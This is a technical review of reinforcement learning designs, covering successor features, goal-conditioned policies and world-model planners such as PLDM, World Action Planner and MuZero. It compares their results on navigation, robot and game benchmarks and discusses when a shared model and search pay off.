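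Touati and colleagues explain that an exact factorisation would give the optimal policy for every reward. In our grid, $d = 1{,}024$ is enough for an exact factorisation. An environment with continuous states would need infinitely many numbers, and with a finite $d$ the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the entries in $B$. For example, if two cells have the same backward list, the agent can't tell them apart as goals. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in practice, the quality of the lists depends on $d$ and on how much of the environment the data covers.

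*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes HILP, a 2024 method by Seohong Park and colleagues, in two stages. HILP first assigns each state a point in an abstract space, so that the distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between the states. Two cells on opposite sides of a long wall should be far apart in this space. HILP then trains a policy that can move in any requested direction in this space. To reach a goal, the agent requests the direction from its own point to the goal's point.

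Some layouts don't fit into such a space exactly. Suppose rooms A, B, C and D form a ring, with one step between neighbours and two between opposite rooms. For the straight-line distances to be right, B and D must both lie halfway between A and C. They would then be the same point, although they are two steps apart. One-way doors are also a problem, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

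### Recent work on rewards that don't fit

Researchers now often call these systems *behavioural foundation models*. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach's spread to humanoid control and newer versions, such as TD-JEPA, that learn their representations by predicting long-term outcomes. The main restriction, unchanged since 2016, is that successor features can express only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) therefore calls the choice of features a critical bottleneck.

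When a reward lies outside the span of the features, the agent normally replaces it with the closest reward within the span and acts optimally for that one. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that this is the best strategy on average for a given set of features if the possible rewards are distributed like white noise, which is rarely true of real tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) gives a different kind of guarantee, which also covers rewards outside the span.

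The closest fit to the reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose 99 ordinary cells have a reward of 0.1, one excellent cell has a reward of 1, and the only feature equals 1 in the ordinary cells and $-1$ in the excellent one. Linear regression gives the feature a weight of 0.089, which predicts a reward of 0.089 for the ordinary cells and $-0.089$ for the excellent one, so the agent would avoid the best cell. A negative weight would fit the rewards worse overall but put the cells in the right order.

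Tu and colleagues address this problem without retraining the model. They prove that the loss from using an approximate reward is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by a measure of how much the agent's state visits change. An inaccurate reward therefore does no harm if it leads to the same visits. Their method adjusts the regression weights to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. It improved performance on most of the tasks they tried, but it can only reweight features that the model already has.

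Some objectives, such as spending equal time in every room, depend on the agent's overall pattern of visits rather than on rewards for individual states. Such an objective can require a random policy, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that ordinary forward-backward representations may fail to produce one.

### Distant goals and changed layouts

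Relabelled goals come from the same episode as the action, so if every recorded episode is 20 steps long, the agent never sees a relabelled example of a goal 100 steps away. Algorithms that pass values back from each state to the previous one can in principle join short episodes, but Sobal and colleagues found that many goal-conditioned methods failed when trained on short episodes. A planner can join short pieces directly by using the predicted end of one as the start of the next, although its prediction errors may build up.

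A changed layout is harder for all of these policies. Blocking a door in the grid changes only one bit of the wall map, but it can make the long-term predictions wrong for hundreds of pairs of cells whose routes pass through that door. A goal-conditioned policy has the same problem, because the effect of the door is spread through its stored behaviour. A planner can do better only if its model takes the new layout into account, either by receiving it as input or by learning from a few new observations. Sobal and colleagues found that only their planner coped well with new mazes.

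### A task that needs many switches

The second theorem in *World Action Planner*, which Zhang and colleagues prove for linear environments, gives a case where a restricted kind of policy can't represent the right behaviour, however much data it is trained on. Neither the planner nor the imitator is given the rewards in advance.

In their example, each task is a direction on a dial. An agent with $A$ actions first chooses between two rooms, then chooses one of that room's $A$ marks on the dial. The closer the mark is to the task's direction, the higher the reward. The marks in the two rooms alternate around the dial. With four actions, the first room has marks at 90, 180, 270 and 360 degrees, and the second at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees.

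For a task at 80 degrees, the nearest mark is at 90, so the agent should enter the first room, where it can earn 0.99 instead of 0.91. For a task at 60 degrees, the nearest mark is at 45, so it should enter the second room. As the task moves once around the dial, the best first action switches eight times, or $2A$ times in general.

The theorem covers policies that give each action a score and choose the highest, where the score is a polynomial in the task's features: a constant and the sine and cosine of the task's direction. Whenever the best action switches, the difference between two scores must cross zero. A polynomial of degree $n$ in the sine and cosine has at most $2n$ zeros around the circle, so $2A$ switches require a degree of at least $A$. With 100 actions, a policy of degree 99 or lower chooses the wrong room for some tasks.

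The planner learns how actions lead to rooms and how rewards depend on the task, and the number of values it learns doesn't grow with $A$. At run time it finds the best mark in each room and compares the two, so it doesn't have to store the switches.

A large neural network can avoid this limit because it isn't restricted to polynomials of low degree. A layer can fold the range of tasks in half, so that later layers treat both halves alike. Each further fold doubles the number of switches the network can produce, so ten folds are enough for 1,024. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to the degree and point out that a score with a high degree might have few parameters.

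Their own example has such a score. If $\theta$ is the task's direction, the first room is best whenever $\cos(A\theta)$ is positive. Although $\cos(A\theta)$ is a polynomial of degree $A$ in $\cos\theta$, it can be written in one line, and a policy that uses it needs no search.

If the marks were unevenly spaced, this formula would fail, and the policy would have to encode the position of each switch. But the planner would need the position of each mark, and there are as many marks as switches. In the theorem, the planner doesn't have to learn these positions because they are known features of the environment. If both designs had to learn them, the planner's storage advantage could largely disappear.

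The theorem also leaves open how many examples a large network would need. A network that hasn't learned the pattern may need a demonstration in nearly every interval between switches, whereas a planner can compute the best action for directions it has never encountered. So the example is better evidence about generalisation than about what a large network can represent.

### Checklist for choosing a design

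| Property of the tasks | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| There are only a few goals, and they never change | Separate heuristics |
| Every goal is a state to reach, and the recordings include routes to similar goals from similar starting points | Goal-conditioned policy, trained with relabelling or contrastive learning |
| Rewards are weighted sums of a few known quantities | Successor features |
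| Rewards are unknown during training, vary smoothly across states, and the data covers the environment well | Forward-backward representations |
| The agent has to act almost instantly | Any of the designs above |
| One short rule gives good actions for most goals | Goal-conditioned policy |
| Good actions are hard to store but easy to work out from simple dynamics | Model plus search |
| The layout changes after training, and the agent can observe the change | Model plus search |
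| New goals require combining pieces of behaviour that never occur together in the data | Model plus search, if the model stays accurate for those combinations |
| New goals have rewards that the features can't express, but the agent can score predicted states | Model plus search |
| Predictions become unreliable after a few steps, but recordings of whole tasks are plentiful | Goal-conditioned policy |

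## Comparing the designs on recorded data and on robots

Most of that checklist comes from theory and small examples. Sobal and colleagues tested parts of it by training a planner and five model-free methods on the same recordings. They built 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments, varying the amount, quality and coverage of the data. The recordings contain no rewards, and each method receives its test goals only after training.

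### A planner that predicts compressed images

The planner is PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model). Like *Fast LeWorldModel*, it has an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor that estimates how an action changes that state. Training reduces the gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real next image.

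On its own, this objective has a useless solution in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state and every prediction is correct. Sobal and colleagues therefore penalise latent states that vary too little or contain redundant numbers. They also train a small network to recover the action from two successive latent states, so the encoder has to keep whatever the action changed.

At run time, PLDM chooses an action as follows:

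1. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal.
2. It generates 500 random candidate sequences of actions.
3. It predicts the latent states along each sequence, up to 16 steps ahead, and adds up their distances from the goal's latent state.
4. It combines the candidates into one sequence, with more weight on those that have smaller totals.
5. It carries out the first action and plans again.

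### Many goals in two rooms

The first environment, Two-Rooms, is a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms with one door between them. A dot starts at a random point and has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room. The standard dataset has 3 million steps in episodes of 91 steps, and about 35% of the episodes pass through the door.

The experiments compare PLDM with HILP, which learns to move in any requested direction in an abstract space, and with four goal-conditioned policies. CRL uses contrastive learning, GCBC imitates recorded actions that led to a goal, GCIQL learns action values for each goal, and HIQL uses one policy to set subgoals and another to reach them. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

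| Method | Plentiful, good data | No episode passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner ranked last when good data was plentiful. Sobal and colleagues suggest that skilful routes in the data help a dynamics model less than they help a policy, because a policy can learn the routes themselves.

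The short planning horizon may also be a cause. Getting from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, so a 16-step plan often stops far short of the goal, and the planner has to assume that a smaller latent distance means progress. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) identifies this as a condition for success in a similar planner. But a point just across the wall from the goal might be close to it in latent space and still many steps away.

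Removing the door crossings hurt every method except HILP. The goal-conditioned methods were never trained to reach a goal in the other room, because no episode covered both rooms. PLDM had no examples of a step through the doorway and had to extrapolate from steps elsewhere. PLDM's lead of eight percentage points over HIQL is uncertain, because HIQL's results had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

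After training on only a few thousand steps, the planner succeeded almost half the time, more often than any of the model-free methods. HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods to do well.

Sobal and colleagues also shortened the episodes from 91 steps to as few as 16 while keeping the total near 3 million steps. The goal-conditioned policies failed on the shortest episodes, and drawing training goals at random from other episodes didn't help. HILP and PLDM did much better. A 16-step episode still shows what each action does, even though it is too short to cover a whole route.

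The results were similar when the recorded agent moved at random, staying within about 10 pixels of where it had been, compared with 28 in the standard data. HILP and PLDM were again the most robust.

Some of the planner's advantage on poor data may come from tuning. In Two-Rooms, Sobal and colleagues adjusted PLDM's learning rate and the weights in its training objective for each dataset, but used one learning rate and mostly default settings for the competing methods. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces a planner with a simpler objective, describes PLDM's training as unstable and hard to tune. The comparisons in that paper keep each method's settings fixed across environments.

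All six methods were trained once and could then be given any goal, so Two-Rooms tests reuse across goals. HILP, which neither predicts the results of actions nor searches, did at least as well as the planner unless data was scarce. Having many goals in one environment was therefore not enough to make search the better design.

### Changing the objective or the walls

In the next test, the agent had to avoid a pursuer instead of reaching a goal. The pursuer always took the shortest path to the agent, which had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so that PLDM chose action sequences leading away from the pursuer's current position. For HILP, they reversed the requested direction. Neither received further training. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the pursuer.

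This supports the claim that a planner can pursue an objective that was absent from training. The test covered only one such objective, though, and HILP might have done better if its direction had been chosen differently. The goal-conditioned policies were left out because they accept only states to reach. They could still flee if another program kept choosing safe destinations for them, but that program would be doing part of the planning.

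The second environment is a family of mazes on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent sees the maze from above and controls a ball's acceleration, so the ball has momentum. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on a million steps of random movement, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, and tested it on new layouts.

Only the planner succeeded reliably, even after training on five layouts. The other methods did worse the more a test layout differed from the closest training layout. In a control experiment with one fixed maze, all six methods reached at least 97% of their goals. So the other methods could learn to reach many goals in one maze, but could not do so reliably when the walls were new.

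| Test | What changes after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Rooms with good data | Goal state | All six methods do well, the planner least so |
| One fixed maze | Goal state | All six methods succeed |
| Pursuit | Kind of objective | The planner beats HILP |
| New mazes | Layout and goal state | Only the planner succeeds reliably |

The maze result is evidence for reuse across environments. Although the walls move, the rule for predicting the ball's next position from the picture and the action stays the same. The planner has to learn this rule but doesn't have to memorise any layout.

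The network's structure helps with this too. In the mazes, PLDM's latent state is a 26-by-26 map, and the predictor calculates each point mainly from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. This builds in the kind of regularity that made the wall map in our grid compact. The model has about 54,000 parameters, compared with 2.2 million for the Two-Rooms model. Sobal and colleagues don't report a goal-conditioned policy with a comparable structure, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of this architecture.

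### Adding run-time cost to the comparison

PLDM took 13.44 seconds to run a 200-step episode in Two-Rooms, while GCIQL took 0.12 seconds and HIQL 0.16. With 500 candidates of 16 steps each, the planner makes 8,000 predictions before every action. Replanning less often reduces the computation, and in the mazes PLDM planned once every four steps.

We can include this cost in a break-even calculation. Let $D_{\text{model}}$ be the cost of collecting data for the shared model and $D_{\text{policy}}$ the cost of collecting data for one separate policy. Let $m$ be the number of times the agent pursues each goal, and $c$ the extra run-time cost of planning on each attempt. The planner is cheaper once the number of goals exceeds

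$$n^* = \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{policy}} - mc}.$$

Suppose the model needs 10 hours of data and each policy needs one. PLDM's extra cost over GCIQL is 13.32 seconds per attempt. If we count an hour of computing as equal to an hour of data collection, the results are:

| Attempts per goal | Goals needed to repay the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 200 | 39 |
| More than 270 | Never |

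With more than 270 attempts per goal, planning costs more at run time than it saves in data collection. If computing costs a tenth as much per hour as data collection, 200 attempts per goal raise the threshold only from 10 goals to 11.

Comparing the planner with a goal-conditioned policy is simpler, since both need data collected only once. If the planner needs 10 fewer hours of data, its extra run time cancels that advantage after about 2,700 attempts, however those attempts are spread over goals.

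Some tasks also have a hard limit on the time for each decision. PLDM needs about 0.07 seconds per step, so it can make about 15 decisions a second. A robot that has to make 50 decisions a second would need a faster planner or less frequent planning, even if computing were free.

Combining the designs can reduce the computation needed. Sobal and colleagues suggest using the planner's output to train a policy, which would suit goals that come up often. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) keeps the search but starts it from a learned, goal-dependent guess. On average, this scored 10.2 points higher than the same kind of planner without the guess. The guess helped more for goals 50 steps away than for goals 25 steps away, because the search budget and planning horizon stayed the same.

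### Robots that imagine their actions as video

The robot system World Action Planner uses a world model that generates video. Zhang and colleagues combined it with a pretrained vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which does much of the planning:

1. The vision-language model proposes moves, rotations, grasps and releases, and marks the target positions in several camera images.
2. The world model generates a video of what would happen.
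3. The vision-language model checks the video for problems such as collisions, and shifts the target if necessary.
4. The world model generates videos for a few nearby positions or angles, and the vision-language model picks the best.

If demonstrations are available, the system can also use a small imitation policy for delicate steps such as grasping. When it does, it predicts what the policy would do from each candidate position.

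The comparison includes $\pi_{0.5}$, a general-purpose robot policy trained by imitation, and DREAMSTEER, which uses a world model to choose among actions that such a policy proposes. The most informative baseline is a "vision-language planner" that has the same vision-language model, controller and grasping policy as World Action Planner but carries out its proposals without first predicting their outcomes.

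| Test | $\pi_{0.5}$ | DREAMSTEER | Vision-language planner | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 20.0% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| New layouts | 1.7% | 10.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues created the new layouts by moving the objects in six pick-and-place tasks. The $\pi_{0.5}$ policy often reached for the target's old position and grasped whatever was now there. World Action Planner had five demonstrations per task in the original layout, while the imitation policies had at least 40.

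The new tasks had no expert demonstrations. In simulation, the robot had to put away a can and stack a cube. The world model and the $\pi_{0.5}$ policy trained on the same 50 exploratory attempts, which gave the policy little expert behaviour to copy.

The real robot had to put a can in a basket. The world model learned from 10 attempts with a green can, all of which failed because the can hit the rim or fell outside. World Action Planner then succeeded in 70% of trials with the green can and 60% with a purple one that was absent from those attempts. A world model can learn from failed attempts what happens when a can hits the rim, even though they are useless as examples to imitate.

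### Where the robots' improvement comes from

The world model accounts for only part of the improvement. On new layouts, the vision-language planner beat $\pi_{0.5}$ by 36 points without it. Using the world model to simulate and revise the actions added another 44 points. On the real robot, the corresponding gains were 10 and 55 points.

These gains aren't independent, because the world model only helps if the system proposes reasonable actions. Two other baselines, SAILOR and GPC-RANK, used the same world model and the same vision-language model to judge the results, but took their candidate actions from an imitation policy. They succeeded on fewer than 4% of the new-layout trials.

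The search method matters as well. Zhang and colleagues gave an older planner, VLMPC, the true simulator instead of a learned model. VLMPC started from the same proposals as World Action Planner and tried 16 random variations, but succeeded only 50% of the time on new layouts. World Action Planner, using an imperfect learned model, reached 66% by revising its plan after a single imagined video, and 82% with six videos.

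The choice of vision-language model made little difference. With GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini, the average success rate on new layouts was 79%, and the planner without imagination stayed at 38%.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether imagined videos led to the same choices as real outcomes. On new layouts, the vision-language model picked the same candidate from both 90% of the time, compared with 64% when the videos came from a rival world model. Agreement doesn't prove the choice was right, since the vision-language model could make the same mistake both times, but frequent disagreement would make the imagined videos a poor basis for planning.

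The experiments give little evidence about how many goals one model can serve. The world model was trained on exploratory attempts at the new tasks themselves, and the number of tasks was never varied. The purple can tests transfer, but the task and the basket stayed the same.

Planning was also slow. Generating one second of imagined video took about 17 seconds, revising a plan took about 30 seconds, and comparing nearby candidates took two to three minutes. The system therefore plans only at the start of each subtask. It also searches over the gripper's target position and angle instead of individual motor commands. Halving the spacing in a dense grid of candidates requires four times as many videos in two dimensions and eight times as many in three. A sequence of 40 commands with seven numbers each has 280 dimensions, so searching such a grid would be impossible.

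### Choices for a repeat experiment

Few existing benchmarks test what these experiments test. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* and found only 11 that explicitly compare a direct policy with one that uses a world model. They recommend running both on the same tasks and reporting the difference separately for each ability, such as remembering hidden objects or completing long tasks. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for reproducible experiments, covers PLDM and could be a starting point.

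Data quality and coverage need separate tests. Random movement produces poor routes but can still show what every action does, while skilful routes may never pass through a particular door. PLDM coped well with low-quality data but badly with poor coverage. Experimenters should therefore record which transitions the data contains as well as the number of steps.

In Two-Rooms, any point could be a goal in both training and testing, so the random test goals were not held out. A stricter test would keep one region in the recordings but never use it as a training goal, as Schaul and colleagues did with the fourth room of their grid. PLDM's networks train without goals, so this restriction can't affect them, and the test would show how well the goal-conditioned policies generalise. A new kind of objective, like avoiding the pursuer, is a harder test for both designs.

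A comparison on held-out layouts also needs a control on a fixed layout, to confirm that every method can learn the basic task. Each method should receive the layout as input and have a suitable encoder. If the planner uses a pretrained vision-language model, the policy should have the same help in breaking the task into steps. When Zhang and colleagues combined two familiar tasks, they had the vision-language model give the policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction for each subtask in turn. The policy usually finished the first subtask and then stalled, because its demonstrations didn't include the movement from one subtask to the next.

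## Adding tasks to see which design gains

If sharing a world model across many tasks makes up for the effort of learning it, adding tasks should help an agent with a shared model more than an agent without one. The relevant measure is therefore how the gap between the two agents changes as tasks are added. A planner that leads by ten points on one task and by ten points on a hundred is the better agent, but sharing a model can't be the reason. The PLDM experiments never varied the number of goals, so they couldn't test this.

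### A planner for humanoid robots

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with EfficientZero-Multitask, an agent that plans with a learned model much as MuZero does. One network with 16 million parameters serves every task and receives a label for the current one. The agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It encodes the robot's state as a latent state.
2. It samples 16 candidate actions.
3. It predicts the latent states and rewards that would follow each candidate, and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards further ahead.
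4. It drops the worse half of the candidates and examines the rest further, until one remains.

A policy network learns to imitate the action that the search picked, which gives later searches better candidates.

The tasks came from HumanoidBench, a set of control problems for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine tasks, such as walking, climbing stairs and clearing hurdles, used a robot without hands. Another 14 used a robot with hands and added sitting, balancing and reaching. Training was limited to a million environment steps.

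The strongest rival was BRC, a model-free agent with a billion parameters. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues designed it for many tasks (*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, 2025), and it also takes a task label as input. The table shows scores averaged over tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is each task's success threshold.

| Agent | 9 tasks without hands | 14 tasks with hands |
|---|---|---|
| BRC, a separate agent for each task | 0.83 | 0.44 |
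| BRC, one agent for all tasks | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| EfficientZero-Multitask | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The planner was slightly behind BRC on the set of nine tasks and well ahead on the set of 14. We can't attribute the change to the five extra tasks, because the robot with hands is also harder to control. The planner also didn't lead on every task. It scored 818 to BRC's 172 at running with hands, but 305 to BRC's 806 on the harder sitting task. Liu and colleagues suspect that contact between parts of the robot's own body is difficult to predict.

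### Conflicting gradients

Liu and colleagues explain the planner's advantage by how tasks interact in training. A task's gradient lists how much its error would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. Two tasks conflict if multiplying their gradients entry by entry and summing gives a negative number. For example, gradients of $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ give $-2 + 1 = -1$, so a small training step on the first task reduces its error but increases the second's.

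Policies can conflict when two tasks require different actions in the same state. A task label lets the network choose a different action for each task, but training on one can still worsen performance on the other because they share weights. The tasks have the same dynamics, so if a dynamics network is large enough to represent them, one setting of its weights is best for every task.

The theoretical analysis turns this into a count of training data. Let $d_{\text{dyn}}$ be the data needed to learn the dynamics, $d_{\text{rew}}$ the data needed to learn one task's reward, and $K$ the number of tasks. The model-based agent learns the dynamics once, while the model-free agent in effect relearns them for every task:

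$$N_{\text{model-based}} = d_{\text{dyn}} + K d_{\text{rew}}, \qquad N_{\text{model-free}} = K(d_{\text{dyn}} + d_{\text{rew}}).$$

Suppose a model-free agent needs a million steps to learn each task, while a model-based agent needs 900,000 steps to learn the dynamics once and 100,000 to learn each reward. Both need a million steps for one task, but the model-based agent averages 200,000 steps per task over nine tasks and 109,000 over a hundred.

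The second formula treats a model-free agent as a set of separate heuristics that share nothing between tasks. BRC's results don't fit this assumption. One BRC agent trained on all nine tasks scored 0.96, while separate agents averaged 0.83, so it must have shared something useful between tasks. Nauman and colleagues also found that gradients conflicted less often as the network grew.

The first formula favours the planner too much because it leaves out the value function and the policy network. EfficientZero-Multitask needs both to guide its search. Both depend on the task, so they can have the same conflicts as a model-free agent's networks.

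### Results with one, four and nine tasks

Liu and colleagues trained their planner on one, four or nine tasks without hands. They compared average scores on the same eight tasks each time, so an easier mix of tasks can't explain the result. Performance rose with each increase in the number of tasks, and they say the total number of environment steps was the same in all three settings.

This shows that the planner benefits from more tasks, but not that it benefits more than a model-free agent would. Liu and colleagues write that model-free agents level off or get worse as tasks are added, but their experiment with one, four and nine tasks includes only the planner. Nauman and colleagues report instead that BRC, a model-free agent, improves with the number of training tasks when the tasks share a robot body.

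Gradient measurements give some support to the idea that a model shares knowledge more easily. The planner's gradients for walking and running were more alike than BRC's. Its gradients for walking and crawling had little in common, but that isn't necessarily a conflict, since an upright robot and a crawling one pass through different states and so train different parts of the model.

Another test casts doubt on whether the humanoid tasks have the same dynamics. Performance fell when the dynamics and reward networks no longer received the task label. If every action had the same result in every task, the dynamics network wouldn't need the label. The tasks share a body and the laws of physics, but their surroundings differ. The label probably helps because it identifies the obstacle, such as stairs, hurdles or poles, which affects what happens next.

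### Learning to predict without planning

EfficientZero-Multitask both learns to predict and searches with its predictions, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict but doesn't search. Its encoder turns each observation into a latent state. Training adjusts the encoder so that a small model can predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will end. The policy and value function use the encoder's output, but the agent never compares actions by predicting their results.

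They compared it with Newt, a planner trained on 200 tasks in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025). Newt receives each task as a written instruction. It predicts three steps ahead, uses a value function for everything after that, and starts its search from actions that a policy network suggests.

| Test | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, after 2 million steps | 0.11 | 0.08 |
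| 28 new tasks, before fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 28 new tasks, after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 28 new tasks, after 200,000 steps of fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The first row covers a very early stage, with an average of only 10,000 steps per task. MR.Q stayed slightly ahead for most of training, but the two agents finished with similar scores. MR.Q ended with the higher score on 17 of the 28 new tasks. It also reached high scores in less computing time, because it doesn't generate and compare predicted sequences.

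These results separate two benefits of a world model. Learning to predict gives a network features, such as the position of an object or the speed of a limb, that a policy for any task can use. Searching with the model lets the agent work out an action that its policy hasn't learned. MR.Q matched or beat Newt with only the first benefit.

But prediction can't fully explain MR.Q's lead. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested TD3, a standard model-free algorithm, without an encoder or any prediction training, and it matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks. MR.Q beat TD3 in three of the four, so prediction did help, but some of Newt's disadvantage must come from elsewhere in its design or training.

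### Two hundred tasks with little in common

The results of MR.Q and EfficientZero-Multitask are compatible. Both train one predictive model on every task, so MR.Q's success is evidence for sharing knowledge of the dynamics. Its success is also evidence against the need for search, which Liu and colleagues never removed from their own agent.

Newt's 200 tasks come from ten collections. They include 49 tasks for one type of robot arm, 27 Atari games, 19 other arcade-style tasks and several sets of tasks with walking robots. Hansen and colleagues found that Newt often did no better on the Atari games than an agent that only imitated demonstrations, and they suspect that these games have little in common beyond their controls.

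This reduces the value of a shared model, but doesn't fully explain why search gave no advantage. MR.Q also matched or beat Newt on the robot arm tasks and on RoboDesk, where a robot handles different objects at the same desk. RoboDesk comes close to the ideal case of fixed dynamics, but it's a small test with only six tasks.

Modelling dissimilar environments also takes more compute. Hansen and colleagues found that a larger network clearly helped when training on many tasks, up to a point. They expect further tasks to require proportionally larger networks, which would cancel much of the saving from sharing a model.

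*Mixture-of-World Models* reports attempts to make one model cover 26 Atari games. They started from STORM, an agent that learns a separate world model for each game. A single STORM with task labels failed to train. Giving it several image encoders didn't solve the problem, because the model still predicted the dynamics poorly.

The mixture uses the task label to choose a few specialised prediction networks from a larger set, then passes their outputs to a network that every game shares. Games with similar gradients also share an image encoder. This agent averaged 110.4% of the human score, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate STORM agents, and took up 972.5 megabytes instead of 1,977.5. That is about as much storage as 13 separate agents need, so sharing saved far less space than in an environment where one model could serve every task.

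The mixture uses its world model only to train a policy, which then acts without searching. *PWM* also uses a multi-task world model to train policies. So even when sharing a model works, the agent may not need to search at run time.

*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes a single planner for 26 Atari games. Its mean score was higher than that of 26 specialised agents, but its median score was lower. Very high scores in a few games can raise a mean, so the typical game may not have benefited from sharing. The planner did especially badly in games with hard-to-find rewards or unusual rules.

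A model that covers many environments can also confuse them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 tasks. When such a model is shown an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner would then find a route through the wrong maze. These errors were most common in situations the training data rarely covered.

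### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) had found signs of the same pattern several years earlier in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They compared MuZero with a model-free agent that had the same network design and replayed past experience in the same way. They trained both agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, and tested them on unseen levels.

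The model-free agent scored 0.36. Training it to predict as MuZero does, without using the predictions to plan, raised its score to 0.45, and MuZero itself scored 0.50. About two-thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore came from learning to predict. The rest came from using the model, both to choose actions and to produce better training targets.

A new level changes the layout of a game but keeps its rules. To test agents on new tasks instead, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, which has many different tasks for a robot arm. They trained the agents on 10 or 45 of these tasks and measured their success rate.

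| Training and test | Model-free | MuZero | MuZero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, tested on the same tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 12.4 points |
| 45 tasks, tested on the same tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 21.3 points |
| 10 tasks, tested on new tasks | 6.8% | 26.5% | 19.7 points |
| 45 tasks, tested on new tasks | 10.8% | 17.7% | 6.9 points |

On the training tasks, MuZero's lead grew with the number of tasks, which fits the argument for sharing. But the agents had 50 million frames of training in total, so each task got 5 million frames when there were 10 tasks and only 1.1 million when there were 45. MuZero's lead may have grown because of the smaller amount of data per task rather than the number of tasks.

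MuZero's lead shrank on new tasks. After further training on them, the agents that had first trained on 45 tasks finished almost level, with the model-free agent at 78.1% and MuZero at 76.7%. This may be partly because the agents had to discover each new task's reward by trial and error. MuZero's model may also have left out details that weren't needed for its original training tasks.

### When search makes an agent worse

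The comparisons with MR.Q and BRC both change more than the search. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of search by adding it to MR.Q itself. They trained a separate agent for each task, so the experiment doesn't test sharing, but it shows how a test of search can mislead. The scores below use a different scale for Gym than for the other benchmarks.

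| Benchmark | MR.Q | MR.Q with search | MR.Q with search and corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Search lowered MR.Q's score on three of the four benchmarks. Model inaccuracy doesn't explain the drop, because MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, a planner that benefits from search in most DeepMind Control tasks.

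Chang and colleagues trace the problem to the value function. Suppose three plans are each worth 10, but the agent estimates them at 8, 10 and 13. The search picks the third plan because it is overestimated. Experience would normally correct such errors, but MR.Q's value function learns by estimating what the policy network would do next, while the planner's choices fill the training data. The policy network's actions become rare in that data, so the agent can keep overestimating them.

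The correction trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, so a plan scores well only if all ten estimates are high. The corrected agent beat plain MR.Q on three benchmarks and did slightly worse on the fourth. Using only two value functions reduced its scores on all four.

Search can fail even with a perfect model and value function. Chang and colleagues give an example with ten actions, only one of which is right at each step. If a planner samples 1,000 random sequences, the chance that one of them is entirely right is 63% for a three-step plan, but about one in ten million for a ten-step plan. Planners such as TD-MPC2 therefore search only three steps ahead and use the value function to estimate what follows.

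This limits how much a shared model can help, because the value function depends on the goal. If a goal is 90 steps away and the planner searches three steps, most of what it needs to know about reaching the goal is in the value function, which it must learn for that goal or generalise from others. In this respect, such a planner is much closer to a goal-conditioned policy than the grid planner is, because the grid planner searches all the way to the goal.

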